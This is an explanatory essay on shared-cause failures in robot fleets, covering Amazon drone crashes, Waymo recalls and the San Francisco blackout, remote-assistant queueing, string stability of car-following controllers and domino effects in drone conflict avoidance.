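A shared cause can also produce failures minutes apart. On 1 October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The NTSB's factual reports on the two collisions describe the sequence in detail but give no probable cause. An independent site, NTSB Reports, has republished both, the first as *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA*.

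Amazon's ground crews scanned the surroundings from a rooftop twice a day, in the morning and around midday. That morning's scan, at about 6:58, found no obstruction. A mobile crane had arrived at a nearby building site at 5:30, but its crew did not raise it until between 7:30 and 8:00. Amazon's information about the area was then out of date, and the next scan was not due for hours.

The first drone left at 9:47 and flew east at about 200 feet above the ground. At 9:49 it hit a crane about 197 feet high, whose operator felt the impact and stopped work to find out what had happened. The second drone left at 9:56, more than seven minutes after the first crashed, and hit the same crane, now stationary, at 9:58, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA*. One drone's battery came loose and caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

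This could have happened without either drone malfunctioning. Both flew the same way at the same height and relied on the same scan, and Amazon's scan schedule left a gap of several hours. The reports do not explain why neither drone avoided the crane by itself, so their sensors or software may also have shared a limitation. A different autopilot might have helped with that, but only if it used a different scan or could detect the crane another way.

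### Two cars and one pickup

The Phoenix case came from a software defect. On 11 December 2023 a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up from behind wrongly predicted the pickup's movement and made contact with it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. This is Waymo's own account, from the recall filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

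Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare, which may well be true, but their rarity offers little protection once one has begun. Suppose the fleet meets one such vehicle a year. If encounters were independent, the chance of another within ten minutes would be about 1 in 50,000. In Phoenix, a second encounter was far more likely than that because the tow truck was still on the road among other Waymo cars. All 444 cars in the recall had the same defect, and β for this scene was probably close to 1.

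The filing also shows why a recall date is a poor guide to when a fleet was at risk. Waymo updated all its cars between 20 December and 12 January, but submitted the filing on 16 February.

### Warning the rest after the first hit

In both Tolleson and Phoenix, information from the first collision could have prevented the second. If robots reach a hazard at a rate of *a* per minute, and a warning takes *T* minutes to change their behaviour, about *a* × *T* more of them will hit it. At Tolleson the drones left nine minutes apart. To keep the second one on the ground, Amazon would have had to notice the loss of the first and halt departures within about seven minutes.

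A simple rule would be to hold all launches on a route after any unexplained loss of contact. If a depot launches a drone every nine minutes, loses contact with one twice a week and holds launches for half an hour each time, the rule delays about seven flights a week. That delay is worth accepting if even one loss in a hundred is due to an obstacle that the next drone would also hit.

The balance is different for cars, because minor contacts are more common and stopping is itself a hazard. Halting every car in the city after each bumped mirror would cause a mass stoppage. A warning can instead make cars near the first collision slow down or take another street, and it can expire after an hour. A moving hazard such as the tow truck is harder to handle because the warning has to follow it. The warning system also belongs on the list of things the robots share, because a false alarm reaches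 all of them.

Warnings are little use when robots fail within moments of one another. If a lost server connection stopped the Wuhan cars, the other cars had almost no time to react after the first one stopped.

### Releasing software in stages

An operator can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to a few cars first. If the update disables cars within an hour and only 5% of a 1,200-car fleet has received it, 60 cars stop instead of 1,200. But a small first stage rarely catches a fault that appears only in unusual scenes.

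Waymo's school-bus recall is an example. The company released new software on 20 August 2025 and deployed it broadly in mid-September, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. The cars already had a feature that made them move on if they were holding up a bus or another priority vehicle. Together, this feature and the new predictions led some cars to stop for a school bus and then drive off while its lights were still flashing. The first known case was on 22 September.

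The filing's figures allow a rough estimate of what a first stage could have caught. The filing reports 12 traffic citations over 51 days in a fleet of 3,067 cars, or one for every 13,000 days of driving by a single car. If 5% of the fleet had run the software for two weeks, those cars would have had about a 15% chance of receiving even one citation. A 95% chance would have required running the software on those cars for more than eight months, or on half the fleet for about 25 days. Waymo could have done better by checking its own recordings for cases that police missed, but an operator would still have to wait longer or expose more cars to find a rarer fault.

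Delaying an update also carries a risk when the update contains a fix. Waymo rolled out the school-bus remedy in steps from 5 to 17 November, and the last citation dates from 14 November. A slower rollout would have left more cars with the known fault, but a faster one would have exposed more cars at once to any new fault in the remedy.

### Writing the software twice

Instead of running the same program in every car, a fleet could use two programs written by separate teams, each installed in half the cars. This helps prevent fleet-wide failures only if the programs fail on different inputs, and in the classic experiments, separately written programs often failed on the same ones.

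John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They took 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately to the same specification, for a simulated missile-defence task, and ran each on the same million inputs. The programs were individually reliable, failing on about 0.07% of inputs on average, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. A later NASA experiment, with 20 programs from four universities, also found more joint failures than expected by chance.

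Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given the mathematical reason in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and separate teams tend to stumble over the same ones. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a given input. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that two separately written programs both fail is

mean(θ²) = mean(θ)² + variance(θ)

If programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. Suppose that one input in a thousand is so hard that half of all teams' programs fail on it, and that no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.05% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.025%, a thousand times the rate if their failures were independent, even though the teams never spoke to each other.

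Diversity still helped in the 1986 experiment. According to its published counts, when one program failed on an input, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 2% of the time, whereas a copy of the first would have failed every time. The 2% figure probably doesn't apply to driving software, because these were small student programs, and systems that two companies train on similar traffic may fail on the same inputs more often.

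Splitting a fleet between two different driving programs makes mass failures smaller but more frequent. Suppose each program has a fault that stops every car running it once every two years. In a fleet of 1,200 cars, a single program would stop all 1,200 every two years, while an even split between two programs would stop 600 about once a year. The split is worthwhile if the city can cope with 600 stopped cars but not 1,200, and makes matters worse if 600 are enough to block the city. The operator also pays for a second development team and a second set of tests, and each program accumulates only half as many miles of driving experience. Using different driving programs doesn't protect against the failure of a shared mobile network. A second network is a more direct remedy for that.

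### One fix for every vehicle

When cars share software, one repair can reach all of them, a benefit that a diverse fleet partly gives up. In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The filing attributes this to cars giving priority to avoiding other hazards or failing to recognise the construction zone. A better list of planned closures would not necessarily fix either problem.

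The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began sending out new software on 16 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had received it without visiting a workshop. If the fleet had used two different driving programs, Waymo would have had to check both for the fault and perhaps write and test two repairs.

An update can deliver an incomplete repair to every car as easily as a complete one. Further construction-zone incidents led to California's freeway ban and another fleet-wide recall in November, so installing an update on every car is not evidence that the fault is gone.

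An operator can also protect the fleet before a repair is ready by changing where and when the cars may drive. Waymo did this for flooded roads. According to a letter from NHTSA, it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps on all affected vehicles by 20 April 2026, while the permanent remedy was still in development. In the construction-zone case, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents, but the new software took six weeks to reach the whole fleet.

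## Planning for many robots needing help at once

When nearly a third of San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars mostly handled the dark traffic lights. Waymo had designed them to treat these junctions as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and that evening so many requests arrived at once that the assistants fell behind. An operator can calculate beforehand how many cars its staff can help in an emergency like this, and how many will be stopped in the road waiting for help.

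### The evening of the blackout

According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours they crossed dark junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling some cars back because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 pm the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for an assistant to reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or bring them back.

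In the city's account, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the trouble started earlier. At 2:20 pm firefighters reached the burning substation that caused the outage and had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. At 5:14 pm an ambulance set out, met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 pm firefighters left for another fire, and a Waymo car blocked one of their units on Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold at 5:53 pm. By then the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive about the same street, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

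Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, once for 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides.

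Waymo told the regulator that the blackout was a "novel challenge" and raised no safety issue that the new rules needed to address. But KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that at a city hearing in March 2026, the company's representative conceded of the hotline that "we did not perform well". The hotline had also failed during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company then too.

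### Counting stops and cars

Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stoppage events in the area, each a stop of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help. Only 829 cars entered the area all day, so many must have stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary from SFCTA, the county transport authority, wrongly reported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, correctly reports it as a number of stoppages.

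Neither 1,593 nor 829 measures how many cars were stopped at the same time. If every stop lasted the minimum two minutes and the stops were spread evenly over all 11 hours, an average of about five cars would have been stopped at once. If the stops averaged ten minutes and all fell between 5 and 8 pm, the average would have been nearly 90. Waymo has not published the start and end times needed to calculate the actual number.

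The total is still high enough to be abnormal. Even if all 829 cars had been in the area for the full 11 hours, each would have averaged one stoppage event every 5.7 hours. At the fleet's average of about 19 rides per car per day in February 2026, that is one stoppage for every four or five rides, which passengers would be unlikely to tolerate on an ordinary Saturday. The true rate was higher, since many cars spent less time there.

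Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This is reassuring about the cars' ability to recover, but the figure doesn't show how long they were stopped, and it includes any car that blocked a junction for half an hour before leaving. In the remaining cases someone had to retrieve the car, and SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two, but the city's records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

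### Staffing for ordinary days

Call centres usually use the Erlang C formula to set staffing. It gives the probability that a caller has to wait, assuming that calls arrive independently at a steady rate. If 829 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes a minute to answer, about 14 assistants are busy on average. With 25 on duty, fewer than one request in a hundred has to wait.

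Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, shows that staffing for average demand can leave far too few remote operators in an emergency. He estimated that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States, based on the rate at which Waymo's test cars needed a human in 2018 and five minutes per request. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment. If they all stopped at once, the last one would wait more than half an hour for help, even with all 19,072 operators on duty.

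Requests that arrive in groups need more staff even when the average is the same. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied this for a system in which one car sends many possible future scenes to many assistants at once. When the groups are large, the workload behaves like the water in a reservoir, jumping with each arrival and draining in between. If requests come in groups of B and answer times vary randomly (with an exponential distribution), the variance in the number of assistants needed is

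mean × (1 + B) / 2

If an average of 14 robots need help at once, the standard deviation is about 4 when requests arrive singly and 19 when they arrive in groups of 50. Staffing for three standard deviations above the mean then requires 25 assistants for single requests and 71 for groups of 50.

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026. According to its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo forecasts demand from past requests, by city and time of day, and from expected trips. Such a forecast can be accurate for years and still fail to predict the jump in requests caused by a blackout. Each request also goes only to an assistant with the right certification, so not all 70 can take every request. Only a team in the United States handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

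### A queue with a limited number of cars

Erlang C has no steady-state solution when requests arrive faster than staff can handle them, because the calculated queue grows forever. In a real fleet, the queue is limited because a car waiting for an answer makes no new requests, so the more cars are waiting, the fewer are left to join the queue.

Suppose that N cars share c assistants. Each car drives for Z minutes, asks for help, waits W minutes for an assistant and gets an answer that takes s minutes. The fleet then makes N / (Z + W + s) requests a minute. If all the assistants are busy, they answer c / s requests a minute. In a steady state these are equal, so

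W = N × s / c − Z − s

When all the assistants are busy, the number of cars standing still, including those receiving an answer, is N − Z × c / s. A result below zero means that the assistants have time to spare and the wait is short.

The table uses N = 829. The values of Z and s are invented, because operators have not disclosed how often their assistants step in.

| Driving between requests (Z) | Time per answer (s) | Assistants (c) | Wait (W) | Cars standing still |
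|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 minute | 70 | almost none | about 27 |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 70 | 0.8 minutes | 129 |
| 3 minutes | 1 minute | 70 | 7.8 minutes | 619 |
| 3 minutes | 1 minute | 140 | 1.9 minutes | 409 |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 70 | 11.7 minutes | 479 |

The average wait is under a minute when cars request help every ten minutes and nearly eight minutes when they request it every three. At the higher rate, doubling the staff still leaves 409 cars stopped. Even unlimited staff would leave 207 stopped, because each car would spend a quarter of its time receiving help.

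The table is not a reconstruction of the blackout, because the 829 cars were not all there at once and the 70 assistants also had the rest of the fleet to look after. One published figure suggests that the table overstates how quickly the assistants could answer requests from the blackout. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Seventy assistants each giving one answer a minute could confirm 7,000 crossings in 100 minutes, but the city's reports suggest that the backlog lasted three hours, from 5 to 8 pm. If it did, the assistants confirmed fewer than about 40 crossings a minute, even if every crossing needed an answer. Some assistants may have been busy with other cities or other questions, or the answers may have taken longer than a minute.

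The queue also builds quickly. If all 829 cars suddenly began requesting help every three minutes, about 500 would be stopped and waiting after five minutes, and nearly 600 after ten. Extra staff who need half an hour to log on would start long after most of the cars had stopped. A real blackout can spread more gradually, as this one did, which gives an operator time to respond if it is monitoring the right metric.

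Sharing assistants between cities helps when only one city is in trouble. In the example, there are 12 affected cars per assistant, compared with 43 cars per assistant across the whole fleet. Sharing doesn't help if a software or server fault affects every car. With 3,000 cars asking for help every three minutes, the wait would be about 39 minutes.

### How stopped cars lengthen the queue

A car standing in a junction holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other robotaxis. Those cars may then ask for help, so Z falls. The questions also get harder, which raises s. A car at a dark traffic light needs a yes or a no, but a car facing a blocked lane may need someone to suggest a path around the obstacle. In the table, raising s from one minute to two when Z is ten increases the number of stopped cars from 129 to 479. Crews sent to fetch a car also have to drive through the same jam.

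This may partly explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended rides. If the cars had stopped sending new requests, 70 assistants could have cleared even 619 waiting cars in about nine minutes. But cars on their way to a depot still had to cross dark junctions, and an answer doesn't help a car that other traffic has boxed in. Some people may also have reported problems late.

Suspending rides shortens the queue only once cars are off the road. In the example with Z = 3, parking 500 of the 829 cars would cut the wait from nearly eight minutes to less than one. Sending those cars across the city to a depot would keep them on the road much longer, so an operator needs a list of legal parking places in each district before the emergency.

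Limiting how long a robot waits for an answer would also help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the assistants, but in the blackout the connection worked and the answers were slow. A car could treat a minute without an answer like a lost connection and leave the junction if it can do so safely. The safety case should address whether a car waiting in a junction is in a safe state.

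### Which car to help first

When the queue is long, the order in which assistants answer requests matters almost as much as how many they answer. Some requests are minor, such as checking whether a car is clean, and a car blocking an ambulance should not have to wait behind them.

Suppose a tenth of the requests come from cars blocking a junction or an emergency vehicle. In the example with an eight-minute wait, answering these first would cut their wait to a few seconds, because one of the 70 assistants becomes free about every second. The other requests would wait 8.7 minutes instead of 7.8. That extra delay is well worth accepting if the system can recognise which cars are blocking something.

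When some requests take longer to answer than others, queueing theorists recommend the cμ rule. It ranks each request by the harm done per minute of waiting, divided by the minutes needed to answer it, and the highest-ranked request is answered first. If two cars block equally busy junctions, the one whose question is quicker to answer gets help first. The rule needs an adjustment for traffic jams, because answering a car further back may not help until the car at the front has moved.

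The hotline needs its own staff. Thirty-one calls in five hours is about one every ten minutes, and if each takes five minutes, three people could answer nearly all of them immediately. The hotline would probably need somewhat more people than that, because police and firefighters in the street may have been calling too and calls bunch together in an emergency, but still far fewer than the number of assistants the cars needed. Since 1 July 2026, a state law has required operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

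### What Waymo changed

The most useful change is probably the one that lets Waymo tell its cars that a whole area has lost power. The cars then have less need to request confirmation at each dark traffic light, so Z rises. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and reducing them means relying more on the cars' own decisions at junctions. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that those decisions are sound, although Waymo hasn't published how many involved an assistant. The message to the cars is also a new shared item, so if an operator marks the wrong area, all of Waymo's cars there will act on the same mistake.

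Besides the alert for surges in requests, Waymo has added a way to prioritise urgent problems. At the hearing, it described its staffing as dynamic but would not say how many extra people it would add during a surge, or commit to linking the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to its software. Without those details, the city can't check whether the new arrangements would cope with a larger fleet.

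City supervisors also asked whether it was wise to rely on assistants in the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's assistants work. Distance probably did not cause the slow answers. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, so a round trip abroad takes about a fifth of a second longer, which hardly matters when a car has been standing for two minutes. Companies that answered the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported typical one-way delays of between 80 and 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility. Such delays matter more when the scene is changing quickly. They may also be longer in a blackout, when mobile masts can lose power.

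When an emergency is predictable, an operator can take cars off the road before the requests for help begin. Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet before the storm of 18 November 2026, according to The Machine Record, but did not pause the service until about 11 am, when streets had already flooded. On 22 November the mayor announced that Waymo had agreed to pause service in San Francisco from the next day, ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). A pause costs the operator a day's fares and leaves passengers looking for another ride. Acting in advance also requires a forecast, which isn't available for an emergency such as a substation fire.

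### Cars that run out of charge

A fleet can run short of energy in the same way, as some of Waymo's cars did in the gridlock after the fireworks of 4 July 2026. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED (2026). BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reported that Waymo's staff and the authorities took several hours to get into the jam and clear the cars. Gazetteer SF quotes Waymo attributing part of the congestion to unplanned road closures.

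An electric car in a jam keeps using energy for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. Suppose it draws 3 kilowatts while standing, needs 4 kilowatt-hours to reach a depot, and normally goes to charge when it has 10 left. A car that is about to leave for the depot when the jam starts can stand for two hours and still get there. If the cars' charge levels are spread evenly between 10 and 80 kilowatt-hours, a three-hour jam strands about 4% of them, and a six-hour jam strands four times as many, about 17%.

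A car with a flat battery needs a tow truck rather than a remote assistant, and a tow may take an hour where remote help takes a minute. At that rate, three trucks need four hours to clear twelve cars, and meanwhile the dead cars may keep others stuck in the jam until those run out of charge too. Before a large event, the operator can charge the cars in the area to a higher level, or send the ones with the least charge away before the crowd leaves.

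A blackout can cause the same trouble if it cuts power to the chargers. Waymo's depots lost power about two hours before the December surge in requests. In a longer outage, cars could return safely from the streets but have nowhere to charge.

### Sizing the support

An operator can combine these calculations into a plan. The steps below use an invented district in a blackout.

1. Find the largest number of cars in the affected area at one moment, using vehicle logs and not the day's total. Here it is 400. For a server failure, count the whole fleet.
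2. Measure Z and s in a drill or a simulation of the emergency, since figures from ordinary days will be too favourable. Here the cars ask every 4 minutes and an answer takes 1.5.
3. Calculate how many cars would stand still even with unlimited assistants, which is N × s / (Z + s). Here it is 109.
4. Agree with the city how many stopped cars its streets can take. If the limit is 20, hiring alone cannot meet it. The operator has to cut the number of cars on the road to 73, or raise Z to about 29 minutes by letting cars handle more junctions without asking.
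5. Staff for the load that remains. If Z rises to 30 minutes, about 19 assistants are busy on average, and a margin of three standard deviations for independent requests brings the total to 32. With four equal centres, 43 assistants are enough to leave 32 if one centre fails. They must have the right certification and no other cities to look after.
6. Time the response. If the message about the blackout takes five minutes to reach the cars, about 225 will have stopped by then, and 32 assistants will need roughly another quarter of an hour to clear the queue. If that is too many, the message has to go out automatically, or the cars have to recognise a blackout themselves.
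7. Plan for the cars that advice cannot free. If 4% of the 225 need fetching, as in the December blackout, that is nine cars, or three hours' work for three crews that take an hour per car. The cars need enough charge to last until the crews arrive.

The operator should repeat the calculation each time the fleet grows. With 800 cars in the district instead of 400, 32 assistants would no longer keep up, even with Z at 30 minutes. SFMTA has asked the state to judge an operator's emergency resources against the size of its fleet.

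## Checking whether a disturbance grows from vehicle to vehicle

A disturbance can also spread directly from one car to the next, without a blackout or a queue for remote help. A line of cars has string stability if each car brakes less than the one ahead, so that the disturbance dies out.

### The condition for a stable line

Suppose that every car in a line follows the one ahead by this linear rule:

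acceleration = k₁ × (gap − τ × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The time gap τ is how many seconds the car aims to stay behind the vehicle ahead. With τ = 1.4, a car travelling at 20 metres per second aims for a gap of 28 metres. k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects an error in the gap, and k₂ sets how strongly it responds to a difference in speed between the two vehicles.

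Now let the leader's speed rise and fall in a regular wave with frequency ω, in radians per second, so that one cycle takes 2π/ω seconds. The follower's speed settles into a wave of the same frequency but a different size. Because the gap changes at a rate equal to the speed difference, the rule fixes the ratio A of the follower's swing to the leader's:

A² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁τ + k₂)²ω²)

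The wave doesn't grow if A is at most 1, which means that the bottom of the fraction must be at least as large as the top. Multiplying out, cancelling what appears on both sides and dividing by ω² leaves

ω² + k₁²τ² + 2k₁k₂τ − 2k₁ ≥ 0

This has to hold at every frequency. Slow waves are the hardest to damp, because ω² then adds almost nothing. Dropping ω² and dividing by k₁ gives the condition for no growth at any frequency:

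k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2

*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives a more general condition for rules that respond to the gap and the two speeds. For the linear rule, this condition reduces to the same inequality.

| k₁ | k₂ | τ | k₁τ² + 2k₂τ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 seconds | 1.04 | Slow waves grow |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 seconds | 2.16 | No wave grows |
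| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 seconds | 2.02 | No wave grows |

Raising k₂ from 0.3 to 0.7 works because the car starts braking before the gap has shrunk much. Lengthening the time gap to 2.4 seconds also works, but each car then takes up more road. At 90 km/h, with cars five metres long, this cuts a lane's capacity from 2,250 cars an hour to about 1,380.

The setting with k₂ = 0.7 meets the condition by only a small margin. Real sensors take time to measure the gap and the other car's speed. If this delay is δ seconds, and the car measures its own speed without delay, the left side of the condition falls by 2δ(k₁τ + k₂) for slow waves. This setting therefore fails the condition once the delay exceeds about 0.09 seconds.

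The failing setting, with k₂ = 0.3 and τ = 1.4, would look fine in a test of one car. A car with this setting, following a leader at a steady speed, reduces an error in the gap to about 1% of its original size in about 20 seconds. But in a line of such cars, any wave with a cycle longer than about 20 seconds grows from car to car. Waves with a cycle of about 31 seconds grow the most, by 9.5% per car.

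Even 10% growth per car makes a disturbance almost seven times as large after 20 cars, since 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7. A 5 km/h dip in speed at the front becomes a 34 km/h dip at the back, enough to stop slow city traffic. The formula no longer applies once a car has stopped, because its speed cannot fall below zero.

Faster waves shrink even with the failing setting. This may be why Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* that moderately long lines of the same unstable car could still damp some disturbances. A car could therefore pass a test that uses only quick taps on the brakes, yet fail on slower waves.

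### Tests with real cars

Human drivers also amplify disturbances. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) gave the classic demonstration in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*. They put 22 cars on an unobstructed circular track 230 metres round, evenly spaced and moving at about 30 km/h, and told the drivers to keep that speed and follow safely. Small variations in the gaps grew, and within about three minutes five cars had come to a standstill. Cars left the front of this jam as others joined the back, so the jam moved backwards round the track at roughly 20 km/h, about as fast as jams do on real highways.

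The first commercial automated systems didn't fix this problem, although automation could have. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead while a human driver stays responsible. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed a lead car that changed speed on a fixed schedule. The researchers added a standstill gap and a sensor delay to the linear rule, then fitted it to the recordings. All seven car models were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following distances.

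They failed by a wide margin. If the delay is ignored, the left side of the condition is between 0.30 and 0.89 for the published values of k₁, k₂ and τ, and it needs to reach 2. Including the fitted delays, which are between 0.15 and 0.99 seconds, puts them even further from passing.

Gunter and colleagues checked the result with seven identical cars behind a leader. When the leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, each car braked harder than the one before, and the last fell below 25 mph, at which point its cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to more than 25 mph, or by about 23% per car. The fitted model underestimated this growth, predicting that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph.

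Korbmacher and colleagues review several later tests with similar results. On a Swedish test track, five cars from four manufacturers took between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds to respond and were string unstable. Ten cars on a Hungarian track were also string unstable. In another experiment, seven cars drove almost 500 km together on public roads, and lines of more than three or four became unstable enough to risk a collision. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the slow responses to manufacturers putting the comfort of each car's passengers first. A gentle, delayed reaction is more comfortable for them but forces the cars behind to brake harder.

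A differently tuned car can damp waves instead. In a 2018 experiment by Raphael Stern and colleagues, 21 cars on a circular track developed stop-and-go waves, and the traffic became much smoother after one car, about 5% of the total, switched to automated control with a long time gap. But a circular track favours the method, because the waves keep returning to the same controlled car and no other car can change lanes into the gap it leaves.

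The CIRCLES project tested the idea in a much larger field trial, evaluated in 2023, with 100 controlled vehicles. The effect is harder to isolate in open traffic because researchers cannot repeat the same traffic conditions without the controlled vehicles.

A short circular track can also mislead in the other direction, because it can be stable with cars that would amplify waves in a long line. *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that on a ring the frequency condition is exact only when the number of vehicles is extremely large. Success with 20 cars on a ring therefore doesn't show that the same cars won't amplify waves on a busy freeway.

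### Newer measurements

Most of these tests used driver-assistance systems, but the newest evidence includes self-driving test cars. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, used more than ten million four-second recordings of one vehicle following another, from datasets including Waymo's and Lyft's. They fitted a standard car-following model to each recording and used the results to simulate lines of 100 vehicles with different shares of automated cars.

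Disturbances grew much more at low speed. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), they grew by a factor of up to about 3.5 from the front of the line to the back. The factor was 1.4 at 20 metres per second and below 1.05 at 30. These are the 95th percentiles for the worst mixtures of vehicles, so disturbances grew less in most simulated lines. Growth was generally strongest when automated cars were common and drove in clusters, but at 10 metres per second human-driven cars also amplified disturbances.

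A factor of 3.5 over 100 vehicles is an average growth of 1.3% per car, far below the 23% in the 2019 road test. Part of the difference may be real, because the self-driving cars may respond faster than cruise control. But the method could also understate the growth. The waves that grew had cycles of about a minute or longer, but the researchers inferred the response to them from four-second recordings. Many of the recordings also come from datasets published in 2020 and 2021, and robotaxi software has changed since then.

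In the simulations, automated cars also followed more closely than human drivers at 20 and 30 metres per second, so a road could carry more cars. But once the road became too crowded, traffic with many clustered automated cars slowed more abruptly. At 10 metres per second, the automated cars kept longer gaps than human drivers and reduced the flow. An operator that counts on its cars to relieve congestion should first check their behaviour at low speed.

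For most robotaxi fleets, waves are a smaller danger than shared faults or overloaded assistants. If robotaxis make up 5% of the traffic and mix at random, the chance that the four cars behind a given robotaxi are also robotaxis is about 1 in 160,000. Traffic lights also break up long lines. The risk is higher when a fleet bunches up, for example when cars leave a stadium or return to a depot along the same road. It is higher still for convoys of driverless trucks, which travel in line on purpose.

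A single operator can have its vehicles tell each other when they brake, which competing car makers find difficult to arrange. A follower then responds without waiting for the gap to change. Korbmacher and colleagues consider this the most effective method in theory, but doubt that it will spread widely soon. The vehicles then also depend on a shared radio link, so the time gap has to be long enough to keep the line stable if the link fails.

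### Aircraft that dodge into each other's way

Drones seldom fly in single file, but a disturbance can still spread among them. A drone that turns to avoid one neighbour may cross the path of a second, which then has to turn as well.

Air-traffic researchers use "conflict" for a predicted loss of safe separation and "intrusion" for an actual one. A secondary conflict is one that an aircraft creates by avoiding an earlier conflict. To measure how common these are, researchers simulate the same flights twice, with avoidance switched on and then off, and compare the totals. The result is the Domino Effect Parameter:

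DEP = (conflicts with avoidance / conflicts without avoidance) − 1

If the same flights produce 200 conflicts without avoidance and 260 with it, the DEP is 0.3, a net increase of three conflicts for every ten original ones. The increase is net because a turn can prevent later conflicts as well as cause them. *The Relationship Between Traffic Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Airspace* (Sunil, Maas and colleagues, 2016) explains that the DEP can only be measured in simulation, since real aircraft always avoid one another. The paper also found that the DEP can be negative in light traffic, probably because avoidance spreads the aircraft out.

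*CAMDA* (Sunil, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2018) measured how the parameter changes with density. It simulated aircraft flying direct routes at 400 knots without a ground controller. Each aircraft looked five minutes ahead for conflicts and, in the baseline case, tried to stay 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet from the others. The density ranged from 8 to 80 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles, compared with a maximum of 32 over the Netherlands in 2017. The study ran ten random sets of flights at each of ten densities, with and without avoidance.

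The parameter rose ever more steeply with density, and this formula fitted it well:

DEP = ρ / (ρ_max − ρ)

Here ρ is the density, and ρ_max is the density at which chains of conflicts never end. If each avoidance manoeuvre causes x further conflicts on average, each original conflict leads to x + x² + x³ + … further conflicts, which adds up to x / (1 − x). This is the formula above with x = ρ / ρ_max. As with a line of cars, the chain dies out only if each manoeuvre causes fewer than one new conflict on average.

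| Density as a share of ρ_max | Secondary conflicts per original conflict |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
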